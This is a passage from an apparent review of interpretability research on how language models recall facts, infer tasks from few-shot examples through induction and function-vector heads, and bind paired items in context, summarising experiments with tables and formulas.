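where s is the subject's vector, and sᵢ and Jᵢ are the vectors and Jacobians for other entities of the same type. For a country, the sᵢ are other countries, so the subtraction removes what countries have in common. The readout gives a ranking of every word in the vocabulary. The researchers then checked how high it ranked the answer that the model gave when asked about a particular relation.

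For capital cities, the model's answer typically ranked about 7th, and the linear decoder agreed with the model 88% of the time. For a person's father, the answer ranked around 5,000th and the decoder agreed 7% of the time, and for chief executives the figures were about 32,000th and 5%. Across all 28 relations, the rank correlation between the score and decoder faithfulness was 0.74. With any one type of subject left out, the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80. It rose to 0.78 after controlling for the number of subjects per answer and how common the answer words were.

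In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. Putting a line break before the original prompt raised it from 0.34 to 0.66 in Qwen3-8B. Within a single relation, the score was much worse at predicting which facts the decoder would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24. Rohweder and colleagues attribute part of this to the data. Scoring by first token counts "University" as a correct answer for many people's universities, and the model confuses some people with others, such as an actor with a rabbi who has the same surname. They describe the main result as correlational because it does not show that the decoder uses the same information as the score.

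The researchers also swapped parts between decoders. Capital city and largest city are different relations over the same subjects, so they could combine the b of the capital decoder with the W of the largest-city decoder and see which city came out. They used 22 countries where the two cities differ and Olmo-3-7B names both correctly. They did the same with the sport and position of 24 athletes. They also replaced the product W · subject with one calculated under the neutral prompt. The table gives the number of correct answers.

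| Relation | Subjects | Own W | Other relation's W | Neutral prompt | b alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The constant b largely determined which relation the decoder answered, and the matrix W could come from the other relation with little loss in performance. For Australia, W · subject presumably raises the scores of both Canberra and Sydney, and the b for capitals then favours capitals as a class. As in the vector-addition account, a constant vector selects the kind of answer, but here a matrix transforms the subject first.

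The matrix still depended somewhat on the relation. One estimated from a prompt about currencies gave only 6 of the 22 capitals and 5 of the largest cities, so a matrix from a closely related relation worked better than one from a distant relation. This fits the finding that closely related relations share a map. The samples are small, and even the unaltered decoders got only 12 countries right. A person's father and mother would have been a better test, because both answers are people's names, but the unaltered decoders for those relations almost never produced the right name.

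### Several contributions to one answer

W and b summarise the combined effect of many layers. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied the model's individual components, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. The conversion from the residual stream to logits is close to linear, so they could calculate how much each attention head directly added to each word's logit. They also separated what a head added by reading the subject's tokens from what it added by reading the relation's.

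For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads read from "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others read from "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, including Italy and Spain. A third group reads from both places. The feedforward layers at the final position also raise the scores of many countries, without favouring the right one. "Italy" scores highest because both the subject and the relation raise its score, although most of these components would not produce the right answer alone.

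Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a test for divisibility by 6. One mechanism adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The number 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 both score −0.5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive score, although neither mechanism checks for divisibility by 6.

The heads that read the subject supply the same facts about it whatever the prompt asks. When the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, one such head still significantly raises the model's score for "basketball". The relation may therefore matter little to this part of the process, and it affects the result mainly through other components. An earlier account of factual recall held that attention heads extract only the attribute that the prompt requests.

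This division resembles the one in the linear decoder, where W · subject supplies facts about the subject and b favours a kind of answer. However, the two come from different models, and no experiment here has connected them. Chughtai and colleagues also used a small, handwritten set of facts and short prompts. Their preliminary results suggest that in larger models, the heads that attend to the relation depend more on the subject.

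Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory of why a subject's vector would contain so many answers at once. They consider a one-layer transformer that has to memorise R random facts about each of N subjects. The feedforward layer could act as a lookup table, but then its size must grow with the number of facts. They prove that a much smaller layer is enough if the network stores the answers in the subject's vector, with one block for each relation:

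subject = [answer 1, answer 2, …, answer R]

The feedforward layer then only has to let through the block for the given relation. The vector's length must grow with R log N, so doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed amount to the length. Total storage is about the same as in a lookup table, but the facts are stored in the subjects' vectors instead of the weights that process them.

Small transformers trained on 4,096 subjects learned something similar. A separate linear map for each relation could read the answers from the subjects' vectors almost perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues then froze the trained network, invented new random facts, and gave the subjects vectors that encoded those facts in the same format. The frozen feedforward layer answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, so it had learned to select the requested fact from a subject's vector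 rather than only memorising pairs. When the researchers made the vectors too short to hold all the facts, about 80% of the errors were true facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

This is the clearest case in this line of work of one procedure serving many facts, but the experiment replaced only the facts and kept the relations. A new relation would need its own block and selection rule. In the theory, the layer selects an answer by filtering out the unwanted ones, whereas in Pythia-2.8b the unwanted facts pass through and are outweighed when the contributions are added together. Both procedures can use the same subject vectors, so finding answers in those vectors does not show which procedure the model uses.

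For pretrained models, Ravfogel and colleagues have only correlational evidence. They trained linear probes, which are maps fitted to read an answer from a subject's vector, on five models ranging from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-14B. They tested three of the models on an established set of facts from Wikipedia. For 53% to 55% of subjects not in the training data, the probe's top-ranked token was the first token of the correct answer. Always choosing a relation's most common answer would have scored 14% to 18%. The probes worked best about three-quarters of the way through the network, which suggests that earlier layers add the facts to the subject's vector step by step.

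These experiments make it likely that much of what factual relations have in common lies in how the model represents subjects. If the early layers have already put Warsaw, Polish and the złoty into the vector for "Poland", a linear decoder may work for the capital, the language and the currency even if different heads and neurons retrieve each one. The success of linear decoders on many relations is therefore weak evidence for a shared retrieval procedure. It fits the template claim, in which the model first gathers facts about the subject and then picks one out, better than the claim that the same components pick out the answer for every relation. This account also doesn't cover relations such as a company's chief executive, where the answer barely shows up in the neutral readout and the linear decoder fails, yet the model often recalls the right name.

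## Copying patterns and encoding the task in few-shot prompts

In "The capital of Poland is", the words "capital of" name the relation. The few-shot prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, dark →" does not name the relation, so the model has to infer from the examples that the answer is the opposite word, "light". Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms for this. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Function-vector heads combine information from the examples into a vector that makes later layers perform the task.

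### Continuing a repeated sequence

When a list of unrelated words starts to repeat, as in "lime fox oak tin lime fox", a transformer can predict "oak" in two steps, using attention heads in two layers.

In the earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and writes a record of the word there into the residual stream. The vector at the first "oak" then contains "oak" and the information that "fox" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the second "fox" compares "fox" with these records. The record at the first "oak" matches, so the head attends there and copies "oak" to the current position, which raises the logit for "oak". Once the text includes the second "oak", the same two steps produce "tin".

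In general form, the rule is

[A][B] … [A] → [B]

Attention heads can copy patterns without any feedforward layers (*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works*, 2024). The copying rule doesn't depend on what the words mean, so it also works on sequences that never occurred in training.

The mechanism is simple enough to analyze mathematically. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025) studied a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal in-context task. They proved that training can move its weights in only 19 independent directions, and their experiments showed that three of these account for the appearance of an induction head. The training time needed for the head to appear grows with the square of the context length.

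Models depend heavily on induction heads when the text consists of repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on synthetic token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than with the heads intact. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect.

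Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued much more broadly in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. In small attention-only models, the heads appeared at the same point in training as the models got better at using earlier text, and removing the heads impaired that ability. They also noted that repeating an arbitrary sequence is a simple form of few-shot learning.

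The antonym prompt is harder to explain this way. "Dark" does not occur earlier in the prompt, so an induction head has nothing to match. A looser kind of head might match "dark" with "hot" and "tall" because all three come first in their pairs, but it would then copy "cold" or "short" rather than "light", which does not appear in the prompt.

### Moving a task from one prompt to another

In 2023, two groups found that a model represents the task itself in a vector that also works in other prompts. Hendel, Geva and Globerson used activation patching in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023). They gave a model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy query, "Plum →", and saved a middle layer's residual-stream vector at the last arrow. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the vector at the arrow with the saved one. If the saved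 vector represents the task of naming a colour, the model should answer "Yellow".

The dummy query ensures that the saved vector contains nothing about corn. The second run contains no examples, so the later layers can only get the task from the vector. If S is the set of examples and x is the query, the claim is that the model's answer is approximately

f(x; θ), where θ = A(S)

A stands for the early layers, which turn the examples into the task vector θ, and f stands for the later layers, which apply the task to x.

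Across 18 tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, this procedure kept around 80% to 90% of normal few-shot accuracy. Without the vector, the models reached only 10% to 20%. The vector could also override the examples. When the examples showed past-tense verbs but Hendel and colleagues inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the examples showed the last item of a list but the vector came from a task of picking the first, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. These tasks were simple and had single-token answers, and the experiments did not show how the model forms or uses the vector.

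Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the information to particular attention heads. For each head, they averaged its output at the final position over many prompts for one task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which turns the antonym prompt into something like "hot → short, tall → cold, dark →". The pairs no longer show a consistent relation, so "light" becomes less likely. In this corrupted prompt, they replaced the output of a single head with its saved average and measured how much the right answer recovered:

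effect of the head = P(light, with the head replaced) − P(light, without the replacement)

They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and selected the heads with the largest values (10 of 448 in GPT-J). The function vector for a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task. The researchers added it to the residual stream at the last position, about a third of the way through the network.

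The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French. It covers only questions that the model answered correctly when given ten intact examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
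| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Models were already fairly accurate with shuffled examples, partly because they can infer some tasks even from wrong pairs, so the tests without examples are more demanding. On 34 further tasks, with the vector but no examples, GPT-J reached 46.1% accuracy and the largest Llama 2 reached 74.2%.

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. Given the prompt "When I think of x, I usually", where x was a word with an antonym, GPT-J never produced that antonym within five tokens. With the antonym vector added, it did so 61.1% of the time.

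A function vector resembles the fixed vector that turned countries into capitals in GPT-2 Medium, but two results suggest that it does more than shift one word towards another. Its effect falls sharply when it is added in the late layers, so the later layers probably have to perform further nonlinear computation on it. It also works for antonyms, such as "possible" and "impossible", which no constant offset can handle. In their teaching notes *In-context Learning*, Atkinson and Harsha (2024) point to a third result from the same experiments, that vectors promoting the same vocabulary can have very different effects on the model.

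This is good evidence that many tasks share a first stage, in which a small set of heads brings a description of the task to the final position. It doesn't show whether the later layers carry out those tasks in the same way. The selection method also favours shared heads, because it averages each head's effect over all tasks. A head that matters for only one task would score low, as would one that makes the right answer more likely in some tasks and less likely in others.

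### Comparing the two kinds of head

Function-vector heads mostly attend to the answers in the examples, and induction heads would do the same in many few-shot prompts. Todd and colleagues noticed the resemblance, but some of the function-vector heads they found did not behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B.

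They gave every head two scores. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much the head attended from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first. For the function-vector score, they used the test with shuffled answers. They then took the top 2% of heads on each score, or about 20 of each kind in a model with 1,024 heads.

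The top induction heads and the top function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by between 5% and 15% in the other five. The function-vector heads were usually slightly deeper in the network. However, the induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

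This correlation can make a simple ablation misleading. Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of the heads, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on ten-example prompts from 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also lowered it more than removing random heads did. The two sets of heads overlapped more as they removed more heads, so some of the drop from removing induction heads could have come from heads that were also function-vector heads.

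They therefore repeated the experiment, removing one kind of head while sparing the top 2% of the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. The gap widened with model size, and in the smallest model both kinds mattered about equally. Function-vector scores showed no clear trend with size, so larger models depend more on these heads without having higher-scoring ones.

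Few-shot accuracy in these models therefore depends mainly on function-vector heads. The test is less informative about the few heads that rank near the top on both scores, because leaving them intact does not show which of their two behaviours matters. But removing function-vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still reduced accuracy substantially, so induction alone cannot explain the result.

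Earlier work gave induction heads the main role partly because researchers often studied small models and did not separate the two kinds of head. According to Yin and Steinhardt, the most important difference was the measure of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues had compared a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss at a token is lower when the model gave that token a higher probability. With the sign arranged so that higher is better, the measure is

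token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500

If the loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6, for example, the difference is 0.4. This difference measures how much a longer context helps the model predict ordinary text, whether or not the text contains examples of a task. Names and phrases recur in long texts, so copying them probably accounts for part of the improvement.

The two measures gave different results in the same models. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the result for few-shot accuracy. This gap shrank as models grew. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head did not affect the token-loss difference much more than removing random heads did. Researchers thus disagreed largely because they used "in-context learning"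 to mean different things, and both kinds of head contribute to at least one of them.

### How the heads change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also scored the heads at eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. The induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly, while the function-vector scores kept rising slowly until the end of training.

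Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had started as induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces them because it is more effective for few-shot tasks. The order of events fits this account, but it does not show that one mechanism causes or displaces the other. The conjecture also does not explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training. A stronger test, which they leave to future work, would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appear.

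They also consider another explanation, in which function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. A head's induction score could then fall because its attention is divided between more jobs, even though it can still perform induction. This would also explain the correlation between the scores. It does not easily explain the ablation results, because heads with high function-vector scores but no strong induction behaviour mattered a great deal.

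Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector scores increased sharply. Something other than mature function-vector heads must have produced these early gains, and induction heads are the obvious candidate. A model may therefore do the same few-shot tasks in different ways at different points in training, so ablating the finished model cannot show how it first learned to do them.

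### Induction over abstract symbols

An induction head copies a particular word, but a similar process could act on a word's role in a pattern. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such a process in Llama3-70B. Their prompts contained two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, as in "cat dog cat, sun pen sun, map fig". This pattern is ABA, so the answer is "map". Other prompts used the pattern ABB, as in "cat dog dog", which would make the answer "fig". The model was right 95% of the time, even though the words were random and ordinary associations between them were no help.

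Yang and colleagues describe three stages, each with its own attention heads:

1. In the early layers, symbol abstraction heads at the third word of each example attend to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on the position of that word and little about the word itself. At the second "cat", the result amounts to "same as the first word", which serves as the variable A.
2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to the third word of each finished example. The variable there was A both times, so they predict A again.
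3. In the later layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays the role of A in the unfinished example and copy it. That word is "map".

To separate variables from words, the researchers patched activations between matched prompts. "Cat dog cat" follows ABA and "dog cat cat" follows ABB, but both end in "cat". If a head's output at that point represents the variable, moving it from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change the final answer from "map" to "fig". Patching had this effect in early layers at the third word of each example, and in middle layers at the end of the prompt. The researchers then used a second pair of prompts with the same pattern, swapping only the two words of the unfinished example. Patching between these prompts changed the answer in later layers, as expected for heads that retrieve a particular word.

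Ablation experiments supported all three stages. As the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. They had to remove almost all of the low-scoring heads in the same layers to do similar damage.

The symbolic induction heads differed from the usual induction heads, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the scores for the two behaviours across the model's heads. The symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score, which led Yang and colleagues to conclude that symbolic induction heads output function vectors. If they are right, a function vector on this task is a prediction of the next abstract symbol. This would partly explain how a model forms the vector, which the 2023 experiments left open.

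The correlation is strong evidence that the same heads do both jobs on this task. However, Yang and colleagues calculated both scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so they did not show that these heads also transmit the antonym or capital-city task, or that a function vector for "opposite" comes from the same kind of symbolic induction. The final stage cannot be the same for those tasks, because retrieval heads copy a word from the prompt and an answer such as "light" does not appear there. The first two stages could still be general. The heads' outputs also retained some information about the particular words, so the model's symbols were only partly abstract even on the ABA and ABB prompts.

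Other models often fail to apply slightly more complex rules. *From Copying to Composition*, by a different team (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 models on prompts with invented word endings. One prompt defines "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then shows three combinations, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the most similar example gives "wug-or-um".

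The researchers compared the probabilities of these two answers. Six models gave at least 70% of the combined probability to the copied answer, eight gave it at most 30%, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while Qwen3-1.7B applied the definitions. The result matters for the comparison of head types because seven of the 12 models in that study are Pythia models. A model can have function-vector heads that support antonyms and capitals and still fail to combine two rules given in the prompt.

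The two ways of answering also developed at different times in OLMo-2-7B, a model with public training checkpoints. At first, the endings in the most similar example influenced its answers more than the value named in the question did. The value became the stronger influence between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens of training. The model began to pick the right form from four options at above-chance rates only at around 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the form without options at about 3.6 trillion.

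Yang, Guo and colleagues continued training a smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, with a penalty that almost stopped ten attention heads that favoured the copied answer from attending to the misleading ending. The model still never wrote the right form. Suppressing a copying mechanism was therefore not enough to produce a more abstract one, which counts against the idea that the abstract mechanism already exists and is only blocked by the copying one. Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture does not depend on that idea, because they propose that the abstract mechanism has to develop first.

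### How examples combine into one vector

Both 2023 methods treat a task as having one vector, but the vector has to come from the particular examples in the prompt. The conjecture in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) is that it is a linear combination of them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested a similar idea, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. To isolate the contribution of one example, they prevented the final position from attending to the others, and recorded the resulting function vector. They then tried to reconstruct the vector for the whole prompt as a weighted sum:

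v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector from example i, and its weight depends only on the example's position in the prompt. On average, the sum accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vector. Inserting the reconstructed vector into prompts without examples recovered most of the full vector's effect.

The weights differed between kinds of prompt because some examples identify the task more clearly than others. "Put → put" could illustrate either forming the past tense or repeating the word, whereas "sing → sang" rules out repetition. In prompts with ten examples of the past tense, three of them unambiguous, the function-vector heads gave those three 61% of the attention that went to examples. When Wang and colleagues blocked the exchange of information between examples, the share fell to 32%, close to the 30% expected by chance. An example's contribution therefore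 depends on information from the other examples.

An attention head determines where to attend by comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. Exchanging keys between examples confirmed that the keys carry the preference for unambiguous examples, because that preference disappeared when ambiguous examples received the keys of unambiguous ones. Letting the examples exchange information improved the function vector mainly by changing where heads attended. It also changed the content that heads carried over, but this effect was less consistent and sometimes made the vector worse.

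These findings also help distinguish between two possible algorithms. Many mathematical accounts of in-context learning assume that a model gives most weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new one, so the best example for the past tense of "ring" would be "sing → sang". Wang and colleagues found that function-vector heads instead give most weight to examples that identify the task, whatever the new word is. On most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples damaged the function vector much more than replacing the word to transform. Capitalisation was an exception, so the source of the relevant information varies with the task even within one set of heads. Wang and colleagues tested only simple mappings between words, not whether the same addition occurs in multi-step reasoning.

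### Building relations from other relations

Function vectors for known relations can also help with relations that have no vector of their own. Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-Tuned Function Vectors*, started with 118 relations, including opposites, causes and category membership. They improved each relation's vector by training it on a small number of word pairs, about 20 for some relations, while leaving the model's weights unchanged.

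They then used combinations of these vectors to solve analogies such as "nose is to scent as antenna is to what?" They added each of the 118 vectors in turn and recorded how probable the model considered "scent" after "nose". A vector that made "scent" likely received a high weight, after a learned adjustment for relations that overlap. The combined vector was the weighted sum

v = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₁₈v₁₁₈

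and the researchers added it to the model when giving it "antenna". They report that this markedly improved performance on difficult analogies from psychology research and from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Without the vector, Llama 3.1 8B had the right word among its top five answers on 57.5% of the psychology problems and 52.7% of the SAT problems.

The result suggests that relations overlap enough for a model to work with mixtures of them. But the researchers trained both the individual vectors and the adjustment to the weights to produce right answers. The improvement therefore shows that the model can use such mixtures, but it is little evidence that the model constructs them when it solves an analogy unaided. Some of the supposedly new relations may also be close to one of the 118 in the pool. Todd and colleagues had earlier found that adding ordinary function vectors could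 produce a combined task, but only "to some extent".

### Tasks that do not fit in one vector

Task vectors are also short-lived. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each example in the prompts had a question line and an answer line. The vector at the colon just before an answer worked well when moved to a prompt without examples. Vectors from other recurring marks in the format, such as the line break before the answer line, almost never worked.

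A linear decoder could still identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks a prompt showed from the vector at any of those other positions. Differences in vocabulary between tasks may have made this easier, but accuracy remained high for tasks that used the same vocabulary. The model's vectors contain information about the task throughout the prompt, but the form that can make the model perform the task appears mainly when it is about to answer. Decoding a task from a vector therefore does not show that the vector would work as a task vector.

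For longer answers, one inserted vector could support several words of output on some tasks that repeated an operation or rearranged a list. When the prompt required different operations on different words, the vector usually supported only the first operation. Usable information about each later operation formed at the comma before its answer. Inserting the vectors from these commas did not fully restore the later operations, so Li and colleagues suggest that the model spreads the description of the task over several positions. The vector for finding one antonym also differed from the vector for finding an antonym as the first step of a longer task, although both produced the same first answer.

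Two of the 14 simple tasks, counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words, could not be transferred reliably. All three models counted more accurately as the prompt included more examples, but the vector taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy. The same tasks were also hard to transfer in Qwen3 models. Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to keep track of intermediate results, which a single vector may not be able to hold or restart. They moved vectors at only one position and one layer at a time, so a more extensive intervention might work. Still, the contrast with antonyms and capitals indicates that not all few-shot tasks can be explained by one vector selecting a stored operation, even when their prompts have the same format.

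## Retrieving paired items from the prompt

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a model needs the binding between Ann and pie. A vector that specifies the task of naming a person is not enough, because Pete and Ann are both people. Knowledge from training cannot provide the answer either, because the pairings are arbitrary.

Variengien and Winsor's patching experiment showed that the vector at the end of a prompt can hold a request, but it didn't show what form the request takes. For this prompt, the request could be "the name in the second pair", "the name that goes with pie" or "the word Ann".

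Before 2025, the usual view was that models retrieve paired items by position. To find the name paired with pie, for example, the model works out that pie is in the second pair and retrieves the name from that pair. This would be a very general procedure, because "second" means the same in a list of foods as in a list of boxes or musical instruments. But the best evidence for it came from lists of only two or three pairs. In lists of seven pairs, researchers still found signs of retrieval by position, though position predicted the models' behaviour less well.

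The earlier paper *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023 version) gives a reason for caution about longer lists. It describes binding IDs, vectors that mark which items belong together. Points between two working IDs often worked as IDs too, but the model had trouble telling apart IDs that were close together. A long list needs many IDs, so some may be too close for the model to distinguish.

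### Three ways to find the answer

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested three possible mechanisms. For "Tim loves tea", the fourth pair in a list, and the question "What does Tim love?", they work as follows:

- The positional mechanism stores the pair's place in the list, "fourth", and retrieves the item at that place.
- The lexical mechanism stores the word in the question, "Tim", and retrieves the item bound to it.
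- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer, "tea", and follows the pointer to that word in the list.

The reflexive mechanism is necessary, even though a model that can point to the answer seems to have found it already, because these models can only attend to earlier tokens. When the model processes "tea", it can record there that "Tim" came before, so a later search for "Tim" can find "tea". A search for "tea" cannot find "Tim" in this way, because the model processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea" and so cannot record in the vector at "Tim" what Tim loves.

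To answer "Who loves tea?", the model can instead store a pointer to "Tim" at the position of "tea". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and copies it to the final position, where it uses the pointer to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found evidence for this route by blocking attention in Gemma 2 2B. When the answer came first in the pair, they stopped the question word in layers 8 to 12 from attending to its own earlier occurrence and the token after it, which reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came second, the lexical mechanism could work, and the question word did not need to gather information from the listed items. Blocking its attention to all of them in every layer left accuracy at 90%.

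To separate the three mechanisms, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts on which each one predicts a different answer:

| | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| Second pair | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| Third pair | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| Fourth pair | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
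| Right answer | tea | pie |

They patched the residual-stream vector at the final position from the second prompt into the run on the original. They chose the last layer before the model retrieves the answer, so the vector should contain a request and not yet the word "pie". The original list then supplies the answer:

- If the request is positional, the model answers "jam". Ann is in the second pair of the second prompt, and the second pair of the original contains jam.
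- If the request is lexical, the model answers "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original.
- If the request is reflexive, the model answers "pie", because the pointer leads to "pie", which Pete loves in the original.

An answer of "tea" would mean that the patch had no effect.

The patch might instead have produced "pie" by copying the finished answer. To check this, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the original prompt. Gemma 2 2B then did not answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod", so it could produce a word that was absent from the list.

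### Longer lists

The main experiments covered nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two binding tasks and two of the models on all ten tasks. In most tasks each group had three items, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and the end but accounted for only about 20% of behaviour in the middle. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted were close to the position the patch specified. The positional signal was therefore still present but imprecise, so a request for the tenth item might return the ninth or the eleventh.

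The other two mechanisms took over in the middle of the list. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last. Both contributed when the answer was in between. This pattern would be expected if each token can attend only to earlier tokens.

Position became less reliable for groups in the middle of the list as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. The results changed only slightly when they added filler to the shorter lists to make all the prompts equally long, so the number of items to distinguish mattered more than the length of the text.

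The 20% figure comes from prompts in which the patch makes the three signals disagree. In an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same item. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the others, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer those two signals pointed to. The figure therefore measures how often the model follows position when the signals disagree, and position may contribute more than that to a normal answer.

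### A formula for the mixture

The researchers combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the item in group i:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) · [i = l] + w_ref(r) · [i = r]

The numbers p, l and r are the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point. In the worked example, p is 2 (jam), l is 1 (ale) and r is 3 (pie). N is a bell curve centred on p, so the positional term also raises the scores of neighbouring items. A square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms each favour a single item. The width of the bell curve depends on the place in the list:

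σ(p) = α(p/n)² + β(p/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. The curve can then be narrow at the ends and wide in the middle.

They fitted the weights and the constants α, β and γ to the patched model's output. With 20 groups, there are 8,000 combinations of p, l and r, and they averaged the output over 150 patches for each combination. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and 15% for the final test. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on the task about musicians. The scores measure how similar the formula's probabilities are to the model's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

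| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three terms, exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
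| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every item | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula reached 95% agreement on average. The earlier view, which puts all the probability on the item at the exact position, did worse than giving every item the same probability. Much of that failure came from ignoring the spread of probability to nearby positions, because a bell curve alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84. Closing the remaining gap requires the lexical or reflexive term, depending on where the answer is in its group. In Qwen2.5-7B, the bell curve alone scored higher on the same task (0.78 to 0.86), so position explains more of that model's behaviour.

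The 95% refers to averaged probabilities, not to the share of individual answers that the formula predicts. The formula also omits some interactions. For example, the lexical signal became stronger when it pointed near the positional signal and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one. The good fit despite these omissions suggests that the three terms capture most of what determines the average output.

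To test longer and more natural text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. The mixture of mechanisms in Gemma 2 2B stayed much the same as the text grew tenfold. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one gained slightly. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest that the weaker lexical signal and noisier positional signal may together explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

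### A shared vector for order of mention

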